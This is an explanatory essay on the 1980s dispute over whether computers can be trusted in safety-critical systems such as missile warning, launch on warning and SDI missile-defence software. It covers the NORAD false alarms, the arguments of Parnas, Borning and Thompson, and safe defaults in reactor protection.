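# Weak and strong claims about computer reliability in safety-critical systems, and the trust placed in automated judgement

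## What computer reliability means, and why it was disputed in the 1980s

Computer reliability is the probability that a computer system works without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. It became publicly controversial in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both depended on computers to detect a nuclear attack and military planners were considering a larger role for computers in responding to one. Computer scientists disagreed about whether anyone should trust computers with these tasks. Some made a weak claim, that nobody had adequate grounds to rely on a given system for such a task. Others made a strong claim, that no computer system could do the task reliably, whatever progress engineers made. (The labels "weak" and "strong" were added later for convenience.) The argument also applies to other safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can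 kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. These now include some systems that learn their behaviour from data.

### Correct, reliable and safe

A specification states what a system must do in each situation it may meet. Suppose an electricity company's specification for its billing program is to send each customer a bill every quarter for the amount owed. A customer who has spent the quarter abroad and owes nothing gets a bill for £0.00. The program is correct, because correctness means only that a program agrees with its specification. But the customer reasonably thinks something has gone wrong. The mistake is in the specification, whose author forgot about customers who owe nothing.

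Engineers call a defect in a system a fault, and an event in which the system does the wrong thing a failure. A fault can go unnoticed for years. The gap in the billing rule has no effect until the first customer who owes nothing is sent a bill for £0.00. That bill is a failure if the program is judged by what the company wanted, but if the standard is the written rule, there was no failure and the program is perfectly reliable. Much of the argument in the 1980s was about which standard to use.

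Safety is separate from both correctness and reliability. A bill for £0.00 is a nuisance. But suppose the company also has the system cut off anyone who ignores three reminders, and this customer now depends on an electric breathing machine at home. The program is as correct as before, but it has become dangerous. A different program might crash every afternoon and still be safe, if the crashes cause nothing worse than late bills.

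Claims about reliability also depend on which part of the system they cover. Hardware wears out and breaks, whereas software faults are there from the day someone writes them. The whole system also includes the sensors, communication lines, staff and procedures, so it can fail even when the computer is sound. Borning (1987), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that reliability is a matter not only of keeping a machine running but also of what its builders intended, "or even of what we should have intended". He listed incomplete specifications, broken components, design errors, coding errors and operator mistakes among the sources of failure. The best-known false alarms in the American missile-warning system came from different sources on that list.

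### The moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, had its headquarters in Colorado. On 5 October 1960 it received signals from a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, indicating with 99.9 per cent certainty that a massive Soviet missile attack was under way. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's own waves. Wright (2015) points out in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the equipment was in a sense right, because something big was coming over the horizon in the right place for a Soviet attack. As with the £0.00 bill, no component had broken, but nobody had thought about the moon when they specified how the system should act.

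Accounts of what the staff did next disagree badly. According to Scripps News' *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*, NORAD followed its procedure and rang Greenland to have someone check the radar. A popular book, quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, has aircraft scrambling, crews fuelling missiles and twenty minutes passing before anyone worked out the cause. The same book calls the radar White Alice, which was really the name of a communications network in Alaska, and that does not help its credit. In a third version, from the website Today I Found Out, in *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD commander named Slemon called off the alert because the Soviets would hardly fire on their own leader. (Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time, at the United Nations.)

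The most sober source is *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents that includes part of an official history from 1975. It describes a report of attack that the staff quickly understood to be false. The calm version is therefore more likely, and there is very little evidence for the figure of twenty minutes. Scientists had a fix working within a few weeks.

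### Simulated missiles, 9 November 1979

In 1972 NORAD began to link its warning sensors into a single computer network. On 9 November 1979 that network sent a test simulation of a full-scale Soviet attack to screens at NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. Earlier false warnings had looked like glitches, but the simulation made this one look realistic. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, it had the unmistakable signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

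The senior duty officers held a "threat assessment conference", the last formal step in the alert process before bringing in the president. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. By Phillips's count in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missile silos went on alert. Schaefer (1981) explains in *'Launch On Warning'* that in an alert of this kind, crews took the launch keys and verification codes out of strong boxes and put the keys in their slots. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

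The alert ended after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. In a later summary, the National Security Archive said the warning screens had shown 1,400 missiles, while UPI (2019) reported hundreds. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. The press heard that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Borning similarly writes that operators fed a test tape into a computer that, through human error, had a live connection to the warning system. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. In its account, software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's main warning computer, the 427M, and its output "inexplicably" reached the live display. NORAD's commander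 conceded that nobody could replicate the precise failure, and four months later he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get one because of a lack of funds.

### The failed chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters near Omaha showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, while a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles. SAC's duty controller sent about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines.

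Officers at the three command posts conferred and had good reasons to doubt the warning. NORAD itself had no indication of an attack, the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and each post was receiving different information. According to Borning, who follows a Senate report by Hart and Barry Goldwater, they cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. The Pacific Command's airborne command post in Hawaii took off even though NORAD had already ruled out a threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

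NORAD left the equipment unchanged in the hope that the error would recur. It did, on 6 June at 3:38 p.m., and bomber crews started their engines a second time. Phillips lists a threat assessment conference for that day too, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says the matter was not escalated to that level. This memorandum was written the same day and is the more reliable source.

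Investigators traced both alerts to a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed NORAD's findings on to the other command posts. To test the lines constantly, this computer sent filler messages in the same form as an attack warning, but with zeros in the field for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits appeared in that field. Borning calls them random, but according to the declassified documents, 2s replaced zeros, so that 000 became 002 or 200. The messages lacked a standard error check, in which the sender attaches the result of a calculation and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Borning therefore counted the episode as both a hardware failure and a design error. However, Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Jimmy Carter in July that NORAD had not managed to make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

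One famous story has been dated to both years. Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive in 2012 dated this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, but the figure of 2,200 fits June better because it looks very much like a row of zeros with some 2s in it.

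According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alerts*, a memorandum to Carter, the Air Force stopped using the 427M as its primary source of missile warning after 6 June. The repairs included adding error checks to NORAD's messages and moving testing to a separate site. Hart and Goldwater still expected more false alerts, with reason, and said that the staff would have to recognise them. Phillips counted 3,703 routine conferences about the warning displays between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 148 that officers called because the displays seemed to show a possible attack.

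Borning criticized the military's reliance on computers, but he thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. People had enough time to use their judgement and did so, and NORAD's procedures called for confirmation from an independent set of sensors. He was much less confident about what would happen in a crisis, when officers would be slower to attribute a warning to a computer error.

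### Decisions too fast for people

A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten or less. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got a call saying that a West Coast radar had picked up a submarine missile due to land off Oregon. No second radar confirmed it, and the object turned out to be a rocket in orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

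Launch on warning would have required a country to decide whether to retaliate within an interval of this kind. Under that policy, a country fires its nuclear missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The policy was attractive because missiles on both sides were becoming more accurate, and a country that waited for the first explosions might lose its land-based missiles in their silos.

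The physicist Richard Garwin designed a version of launch on warning for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. About 50 Minuteman missiles would launch on evidence from infrared satellites and stay unarmed until a coded command armed them in flight. National leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. Schaefer reports that Garwin accepted that some chance of error would remain and thought the risk worth taking. Borning objected that the scheme dropped the requirement for two different kinds of sensor, and that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and could not tell that they were unarmed. William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research and a great enthusiast for military electronics, said that launch on warning amounted to "turning over the decision to start World War III".

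It was hard to tell how far either side had adopted the policy. SAC's General Ellis testified that the United States had this option and must maintain it. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that his country was adopting the policy.

That same month, in a speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against ballistic missiles that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to pursue it. The first of its several layers would leave people even less time to decide, because it had to hit Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning, within about 90 seconds of detection. No president could decide that quickly, so the decision would fall to software. A study team working for the Defense Department estimated that this software would take 6 to 10 million lines of code.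 The programme's director suggested to Congress that important parts of the system should go under automatic control only in a crisis, which Borning thought was the worst possible time for it to go off by accident.

### Where the argument took place

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American association, did much to organise the critics. Its chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, prepared the paper *Computer Unreliability and Nuclear War* for a symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war in October 1983. Borning had help from more than a dozen of the association's members. Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, sued the Secretary of Defense in February 1984 with the association's advice and endorsement. He argued that a launch-on-warning capability in peacetime unconstitutionally delegated Congress's power to declare war. Britain had its own group, Computing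 and Social Responsibility.

The quickest exchanges were by email. An arms-control list at MIT carried many of them, and in the summer of 1985 Peter Neumann, of the research institute SRI International, began to moderate the RISKS forum, a digest on the dangers of computing. The 28 August 1985 issue of *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985) gives a fair idea of the range of opinion. Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software that destroys errant missiles at Cape Canaveral, pointed out that nobody could fully test his system either, but he considered its risk of failure acceptably low. Jim Horning, a software researcher, had spent a day with the Pentagon's panel on computing for missile defence and found its members neither crazy nor foolish. They accepted that existing techniques could not produce the software in the original plan, but they had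 not yet ruled out changing the problem into one they could solve.

The sharpest exchange in the issue was between John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from that same panel. McCarthy complained that opponents of missile defence were claiming an authority they did not have. He wrote that no accepted principle of computer science allowed anyone to conclude that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. Parnas answered that he had never said so. He claimed that nobody could know the debugging had succeeded, a position he called "much weaker and safer".

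## The weak claim: we have no adequate grounds to rely on the system

### What the two claims say

Parnas's reply to McCarthy depended on distinguishing the weak claim, which concerns the evidence that people have about a given system, from the strong claim, which concerns every system that anyone could build.

Suppose a hiker stranded in the snow has a single match, made by a new, untried process. The match may be good, but the only way to find out is to strike it, so the hiker has no adequate grounds to rely on it beforehand. This doesn't imply that a reliable match is impossible. Even if the match lights, the hiker hasn't learned much about its reliability, because bad matches sometimes light too. If a factory lit thousands of these matches without a dud, that would refute the strong claim about matches, but not about any harder task.

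The weak claim has two versions. In the first, we lack adequate grounds to rely on the system today, but somebody could supply them. In the second, no feasible test before use could supply them. The second version is much more serious, and it is the one Borning and Parnas mostly argued for. It can sound like the strong claim because it implies that people will never know beforehand whether the system works, but it allows that the system might work.

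### Borning's argument from doubt

Borning thought that neither superpower could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assume computers will work without failure. He set out only to show "considerable doubt that adequate reliability can be achieved", not to prove that failures would occur. He held these computer systems to a higher standard than any others because a failure could help start a nuclear war.

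Some of Borning's evidence concerned faults that better engineering could remove. NORAD's largest computers used a mid-1960s design. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 per cent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command network succeeded. The general in charge of NORAD's combat operations once picked up the special telephone to the Pentagon to show a visitor how it worked, and nothing happened because he did not know he had to dial 0 for the operator. These are grounds for distrusting a particular system at a particular time, and Borning accepted that existing techniques could bring large improvements.

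Borning's main argument is that confidence in a very complex warning system must come from a long period of testing under actual use. Designers cannot realistically foresee every circumstance in which such a system will operate, and a simulation covers only what its designers thought of. Routine operation tests the system in peacetime, and it soon exposed the problem of the moon over Thule. But warning systems also have to work when both superpowers are on high alert, and nobody can stage a series of nuclear crises to test this. The specifications also keep changing as each side adds new weapons, and Borning cited an estimate that a correction to a program has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error.

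Borning's argument about crises is good, but he never said how much reliability would be adequate, and all machines and people sometimes fail. A warning system with occasional errors may be acceptable if officers have time to catch them, as they did in 1979 and 1980. His argument is therefore strongest against launch on warning, which would take that time away.

### Why software gives so few grounds for confidence

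Parnas reached a firmer conclusion about missile defence. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no general objection to defence work. When he resigned from the Pentagon's panel on 28 June 1985, he enclosed eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which begin by explaining why software is less trustworthy than other engineering products.

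An engineer who has tested a beam with loads of 10 and 12 tonnes can be fairly sure how it will behave under 11. Continuous functions describe the beam's behaviour, so a small change in the load produces only a small change in the result. Software is not continuous, so a billing program that handles £5 and £10 correctly may still go wrong at £0.00.

Computer hardware isn't continuous either, and it has a huge number of possible states. But engineers build most of it from many copies of a few small circuits, each of which they can test exhaustively. Software lacks this repetition because programmers seldom have a reason to write the same thing thousands of times. So engineers can't test every case or safely infer the untested cases from the tested ones. Programmers can divide a program into small parts and analyse each, but the surprises come from how the parts combine. They can also replace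 continuous mathematics with logic, but Parnas found that the resulting expressions were often harder to understand than the program itself. He called the difference between software and other engineering fundamental and did not expect better technology to remove it.

On its own, this argument would also rule out relying on software that people use every day. Parnas described programming as a craft of trial and error. Companies release a program when the rate at which they find new errors has fallen to a level managers accept, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain. The grounds for trusting ordinary software therefore come mostly from using and repairing it, and Parnas thought neither would be possible with missile defence.

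Parnas did not expect research to provide adequate grounds for relying on the system. Since 1977 he had been rebuilding a real-time program for the US Navy with the best academic methods, a project that was meant to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. The methods reduced errors but didn't eliminate them, and using the methods well took experience with similar systems, which nobody had for missile defence. He was even less hopeful about the artificial intelligence of the time, in which programmers encoded experts' rules of thumb and added a rule whenever they met a case the existing rules didn't cover. Nobody could tell when such a program would fail. There may also have been no experts to copy, because Parnas doubted that any human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

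### Parnas's six premises and the replies

Parnas listed six characteristics of the proposed software and concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is the more serious grade of the weak claim. The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its own view in December 1985. Its chairman, Danny Cohen, and another member, Charles Seitz, debated Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT that year.

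The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that engineers could develop the necessary computers and software within several years. But it conceded that software technology was developing against "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and it blamed contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an accessory. It proposed redesigning the whole defence so that the software would be easier to write and test.

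**Unknown targets.** The software would have to track missiles whose flight characteristics nobody could know for certain before the battle, and distinguish them from equally unfamiliar decoys. Programmers base their methods for recognizing targets and filtering out noise on assumptions about the enemy's weapons. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if the Soviet Union changed those weapons at the last moment.

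In *Computing for SDI*, one of several replies he drafted under his initials, McCarthy (JMC 1985) said that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about the enemy, which made mathematical proof especially important. This doesn't explain how to make the programs adapt, and a proof needs a specification, which was missing. The Eastport Study Group answered more concretely that light decoys separate from heavy warheads when they re-enter the atmosphere, whatever the enemy intends. But this final phase may last as little as 40 seconds, and the premise still holds for the rest of the flight.

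An attacker would try to destroy or jam parts of the missile defence system, so nobody could predict which computers, sensors and communication lines would still be working. Parnas knew of programs that coped with losing components, but only where past experience showed which failures were likely, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. Missile defence met none of these conditions.

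The panel's design partly addresses this problem. Orbiting weapons would form battle groups that could act on local information, with central control only for the most important decisions. The panel argued that a missile defence, unlike a bank's computer system, does not need a single consistent record of events. Close coordination, such as stopping two stations from shooting at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. Losing a few stations would then weaken the defence by little more than what those stations contributed. Borning objected that each battle station would now have to perform the functions of the whole system. The stations would also still affect one another, because they would need to share tracking data and the noise created when one destroyed a warhead could confuse another's sensors.

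Parnas pointed out that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Faults in aircraft software still appeared in combat, even after flight tests that closely resembled battle. A missile defence system could not be tested under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for.

The panel agreed that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, but said the same was true of America's nuclear missiles. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many of a large number would hit, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If battle stations depended little on each other, testing a few could likewise substitute for testing them all together. The panel also wanted to run the real software through very many simulated battles, and to keep testing the deployed system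 with simulated attacks.

This is the best of the replies because it offers a feasible source of evidence. If it worked, it would defeat the claim that no test before use could supply adequate grounds. But the inference assumes that the stations fail independently, which is doubtful if they all run the same program and meet the same unfamiliar decoy. The tests would also have to reproduce the enemy's tactics, so the problem of the unknown targets remains. McCarthy proposed simulations more demanding than the real world. They could show that the software copes with heavier attacks, but not that it copes with a trick nobody anticipated.

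The defenders' favourite precedent was the American telephone network. In the same July drafts, McCarthy said that AT&T's electronic switching program, which he put at about 10 million instructions, had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it from end to end. *Statement on SDI* (JMC, 1985), a draft from August, put it at close to 50 million lines, so the size of the example is uncertain. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, told a Senate subcommittee in December that the network was more reliable than its individual components. Parnas replied that people used the telephone system constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). In a later study of the network's failures, Kuhn (1997) found that human intervention was one key to its reliability, which also weakens the comparison,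 because a defence that has to act within 90 seconds would allow very little human intervention.

Parnas argued that software becomes reliable through corrections made in the field, and that a nuclear war would be over too soon for any. Programmers often make such corrections to military software. He recalled that the Navy flew them out to its ships by helicopter, and that during the Vietnam War they left notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. In the MIT debate, Cohen offered the space shuttle as an example of a large, complex system that worked. Parnas answered that NASA can delay a launch up to the last second, but the president cannot ask the Soviet Union to delay a war. The panel's plan for constant testing in orbit would let programmers repair some faults in peacetime, but it would not help with faults that first appear in battle.

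Some calculations have hard deadlines and are useless if they finish late. To guarantee that they finish on time, programmers usually work out a schedule for the heaviest load the system will meet. Parnas argued that nobody could do this for missile defence, because the load would depend on the enemy's attack.

Looser coordination eases this problem. In the panel's design, a station could use information from other stations if it arrived in time and carry on without it otherwise. But the Soviet Union would still choose how many missiles to launch from one region. The panel calculated that if every launch came from one place, only 2.5 per cent of the orbiting weapons would be in range while the missiles' engines were burning. The few stations overhead would then have the largest load and the least time to handle it.

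By every estimate, the missile-defense software would be the largest software project ever attempted, and its many parts would change independently for years. In the August draft, McCarthy extended his point about the principles of computer science to size, arguing that none of them forbids 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. He was responding to Anthony Ralston, who had told the journal *Science* that there was no prospect of writing so many in any foreseeable future. Scientific American introduced *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) with the warning that reliable software for this purpose "may be impossible".

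McCarthy was right about the principles, but he was replying to the strong claim, which Parnas did not need. In the MIT debate, Parnas said his argument did not depend on the software's size (Bowyer, 2002, *"Star Wars" Revisited*). Parnas was partly to blame for the confusion, because he had introduced his essays by saying that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". He also wrote that he could not build this one even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

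In a new draft of his statement in December, McCarthy distinguished more carefully between critics who appealed to principles of computer science and those who merely gave a professional opinion. He proposed a survey of earlier projects to find out what share of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software. He had the impression from newspapers that hardware caused far more trouble, which would leave room to spend more on software if missile defence required it. The survey would have provided useful evidence about whether engineers could build the system, but much less about whether they could trust it on first use, because the earlier projects had all had the chance to test and repair their software.

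Bowyer, who built a university course around the MIT debate, summarizes it as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchies well and that a hierarchy divides naturally into parts, which are easier to build and test. Bowyer judged that this did not refute Parnas's technical argument. His judgement is fair to Seitz's presentation but slightly unfair to the written report, which did propose a way to test the system. However, that proposal depends on the parts being independent of one another, which nobody had demonstrated.

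### A perfect shield or a partial one

Several of the replies change the requirement. Parnas took the phrase "impotent and obsolete" in Reagan's speech at face value. A country that means to give up its own missiles needs extremely high confidence in its shield. Seitz emphasised the part of the speech in which Reagan ordered a research programme to "begin" eliminating the threat. According to Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990), Cohen regarded any progress towards missile defence as a major accomplishment.

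The panel expected the first deployments to intercept enough warheads to make Soviet planners less certain of success, but not to be "near-perfect". McCarthy likewise wrote that deterrence did not require perfection, and Buchsbaum told the Senate that a large system could compensate for errors. By 1990 the programme had three phases, and Adams describes the first as intended to reduce Soviet planners' confidence. Only the third aimed to dominate the threat from nuclear missiles.

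Engineers can reasonably replace an impossible requirement with a possible one, but how much they gain here depends on the kind of failure. A defence that misses one warhead in five may still be worth having. If a software fault stops the whole system in the first minute, however, even a partial defence is lost. Parnas had warned the Senate about this kind of "catastrophic" failure.

Deterrence is a better argument for the lower requirement. Soviet planners could not have tested the American defence either, so they could not have counted on it to fail. Their doubt might have discouraged an attack even if nobody had adequate grounds to rely on the defence. But, as Borning argued, it would be unwise to give up deterrence for a system that nobody could trust, so the United States would have to keep its own missiles and abandon the goal in Reagan's speech.

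Congress asked its own research arm, the Office of Technology Assessment, to examine the software, and the resulting report, *SDI* (1988), supported the critics. It found a significant probability that the defence would fail catastrophically because of its software, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputed the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure* put it more strongly, as "a very good chance" of such a failure the first and only time anyone needed the system. Both versions go further than Borning and Parnas, who argued that nobody could be confident the system would work. An estimate that failure was fairly likely needs more evidence than that claim does, and by the Heritage Foundation's account this one rested largely on the size and complexity of the software.

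### What later missile defences show

The United States never deployed the system Reagan proposed, so nobody has directly tested Parnas's conclusion. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) credits the research with preparing the way for today's missile defences. By 2001, however, American planners were preparing for a much smaller attack, either a handful of warheads from a hostile state with relatively simple countermeasures or a few launched by accident from Russia or China.

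The early results were poor even for this easier task. Bowyer cites 20 attempts over about 15 years to destroy a target by colliding with it, six of which succeeded. None of the targets made serious use of decoys or other tricks, and no test used a real battle-management system that combined data from various sensors. The successes show that an interceptor can hit a cooperative target. Early versions of most things fail, so the failures do not support the strong claim.

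One dispute from those years concerned the problem of unknown targets. Nira Schwartz, a whistle-blower, alleged that the contractor TRW had exaggerated how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. A team that examined the allegations found that the programs were well designed and worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about the warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Parnas had said something very similar in 1985. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, was prepared to deploy some defences before testing was complete. He argued in 2001 that even a defence that did not work properly would make an adversary think twice, which is again the argument from deterrence.

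Relying on a defence that an army uses against repeated small attacks is easier to justify than relying on Reagan's shield, because each attack is a realistic test and programmers can repair the software before the next one. A good record under those conditions would be adequate grounds for relying on that defence against similar attacks, but would be little evidence of how it would handle a first encounter with thousands of warheads. Bowyer suggests that people find the smaller task more feasible because they can imagine building in enough spare capacity to survive some failures. Spare capacity would help with heavy loads and lost components, but not if the software sent every spare interceptor after a decoy.

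## The strong claim: no computer could ever do the task reliably

Parnas denied making the strong claim, but the British critic Henry Thompson made it openly. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, he concluded that nobody could have reliable automatic safety controls for nuclear reactors or reliable automatic launch on warning: "Not now, not in five years, not ever."

Thompson wrote the article with the British group Computing and Social Responsibility. The surviving copy gives no date or place of first publication, but the article probably dates from 1984 or soon after. Thompson writes that NATO and the Warsaw Pact have recently installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets, and NATO began installing its missiles in late 1983. According to the University of Edinburgh, where he became a professor, Thompson had degrees in computer science and linguistics. His argument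 depends on a problem linguists know well, that the same signal can mean different things in different contexts.

### Thompson's argument

Thompson was writing about expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' rules. Parnas distrusted them too. One was already helping companies find mineral deposits. Planners hoped similar programs could make quick decisions from large amounts of imprecise information, for example in power stations and missile forces. Thompson thought the idea appealed to them because few people on either side of the debate knew what computers could do. A planner could admit that no person could do a task and then give it to a computer.

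He conceded at the start that engineers might build reliable hardware, and that programmers might write software that matched its specification exactly. He thought the problem was the specification itself, and his example is the £0.00 bill. When a shop blames a mistake on the computer, he pointed out, the computer has applied a rule in a situation that the rule's author did not have in mind, rather than made an arithmetic error.

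On this argument, a computer can judge reliably only if its designers have described in advance every circumstance that might affect the judgement. The designers of a billing program can more or less do this, after some trial and error, because account balances are simple and unambiguous. But the meaning of an infrared reading or a radar signal depends on what else is happening, and nobody can list everything that might happen. So the specification will always omit some situation, as the one at Thule omitted the moon. Users of an ordinary program would find the gap and a programmer would fix it, but after a meltdown or a missile launch, a fix would come too late. Simulation won't reveal the gap beforehand, because the people who write the simulation work from the same incomplete description. Such a system therefore needs a person to check its decisions, and nobody should use it where there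 is no time for the check.

The first step requires too much. Designers don't have to think of situations one by one, because a rule covers whole classes of them. For example, a rule to bill each customer for any unpaid units gives the right result for millions of people its author never thought about, but goes wrong for one unusual group. An unforeseen situation causes a failure only if the existing rules handle it badly.

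Thompson's own remedy, human supervision, also counts against this step, because supervisors have no exhaustive description of the world either. If reliable judgement always requires one, supervisors are no help. Thompson presumably meant that people can judge reliably without one, although judgement by fixed rules might still require it. But then his argument applies to expert systems and not to every possible computer, and he would need to add a good deal to it to cover programs that learn from examples.

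The view that computers cope badly with the unforeseen had official support for years afterwards. In the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), a British study group wrote that people were still needed to handle unanticipated situations because nobody knew how to program computers for them. It considered expert systems and neural networks too undependable for the most safety-critical uses, but only "at present".

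Thompson's second step, that a complete description is impossible in principle, has less support than he needs. He cites the New York blackout of 1965, in which, by his account, every computer monitoring and controlling the grid did exactly what its specification required. This shows that one specification missed an important combination of generator faults, but not that every specification must miss something important. When he sums up the conditions for his argument, he says only that complexity makes exhaustive description "extremely difficult". This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it isn't enough to justify "not ever".

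His point about simulation, which Borning also made, holds when the program and its test share the same assumptions. Designers can partly avoid this problem by connecting a system to its real sensors and leaving its output disconnected. If a launch-on-warning computer were tested this way, its sensors would detect the moon within a month, but the test probably wouldn't include the kind of crisis that worried Borning.

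### From infallible to reliable

Even if every step were sound, the argument would show only that the system will sooner or later face a situation for which it has no good rule, and so is not infallible. Thompson concludes instead that it cannot be reliable, using "reliable" and "infallible" as if they meant the same thing.

Reliability is a probability, and it can be high even when a system's specification has gaps. If designers overlook the circumstances behind one in every 5,000 decisions, and the system gets half of those decisions wrong, the gaps cause one failure in 10,000 decisions. Whether that is good enough depends on the task. To reach his conclusion, Thompson needed to show that unforeseen situations would always cause failures more often than the task allowed, but he gave no frequencies.

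Schaefer reported in 1981 that even supporters of launch on warning did not think it could be absolutely reliable. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, called launch on warning "technically viable" in 1969 but opposed it, partly because of the danger of a false alarm. He and supporters such as Garwin disagreed about how much risk was worth taking, so proving that the risk was above zero would not have settled their disagreement.

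Borning used a similar standard when he wrote that technical improvements could not ensure that nuclear weapons computers "will always function correctly". No improvement to any machine could ensure that. This standard weakens his argument less, because he was making only the weak claim and had other reasons for it.

### When shutting down is safe

Designers can do without an exhaustive description if the system has a safe default, an action that does little harm in almost any situation. In a reactor protection system, the safe default is a trip, which stops the nuclear chain reaction. Designers can describe the range in which the reactor normally runs and have the system trip whenever a measurement leaves that range, without having to imagine every accident. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists some of the measurements and calculations at one British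 plant, including neutron flow at several power levels and the power produced per metre of fuel. An accident that nobody had thought of would probably still push some such quantity past its limit.

The default also helps when the computer itself breaks down. Designers can have it test its memory and processors continuously and move towards a trip if a test fails, so a broken computer is more likely to shut the reactor down than to leave it unprotected.

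Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues, in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, distinguish between the software failing to act when it should and acting when it shouldn't. For a reactor the second failure is much less serious, and often the owner loses only some electricity production. But an unnecessary shutdown, or trip, still puts some strain on the plant, and the fuel goes on producing heat afterwards, so the protection system must keep the reactor in a safe state as well as stop it. Designers therefore can't let the system trip at every small fluctuation, although they can make it strongly favour tripping.

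In launch on warning, a false alarm or a missed attack could be a catastrophe. A computer that fired whenever the readings looked abnormal would have launched missiles in response to the moon, but if it always held fire on abnormal readings, an enemy could prevent retaliation by attacking in an unusual way. The computer has to recognise an attack and distinguish it from everything that resembles one, so it needs far more of the description that Thompson said nobody could write.

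Holding fire is the obvious default for a country whose submarines would survive an attack, but such a country can wait for the first explosions before retaliating, so it has much less need for launch on warning. Garwin designed his scheme for the case in which the submarines had become vulnerable, where holding fire might mean losing the ability to retaliate.

Thompson put reactors and missiles together because designers get no second chance with either. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations separated systems that have a safe state from those that don't. A protection system with a safe state mainly has to respond properly to a set of demands that engineers understand fairly well. An aircraft's flight controls have no safe state, since the pilot can't switch everything off in mid-air, and their designers must try much harder to identify unexpected events in advance.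 The committee's distinction is better here because it groups launch on warning with the aircraft, although a launch-on-warning system must also deal with an enemy who may be trying to deceive it.

### Sizewell B

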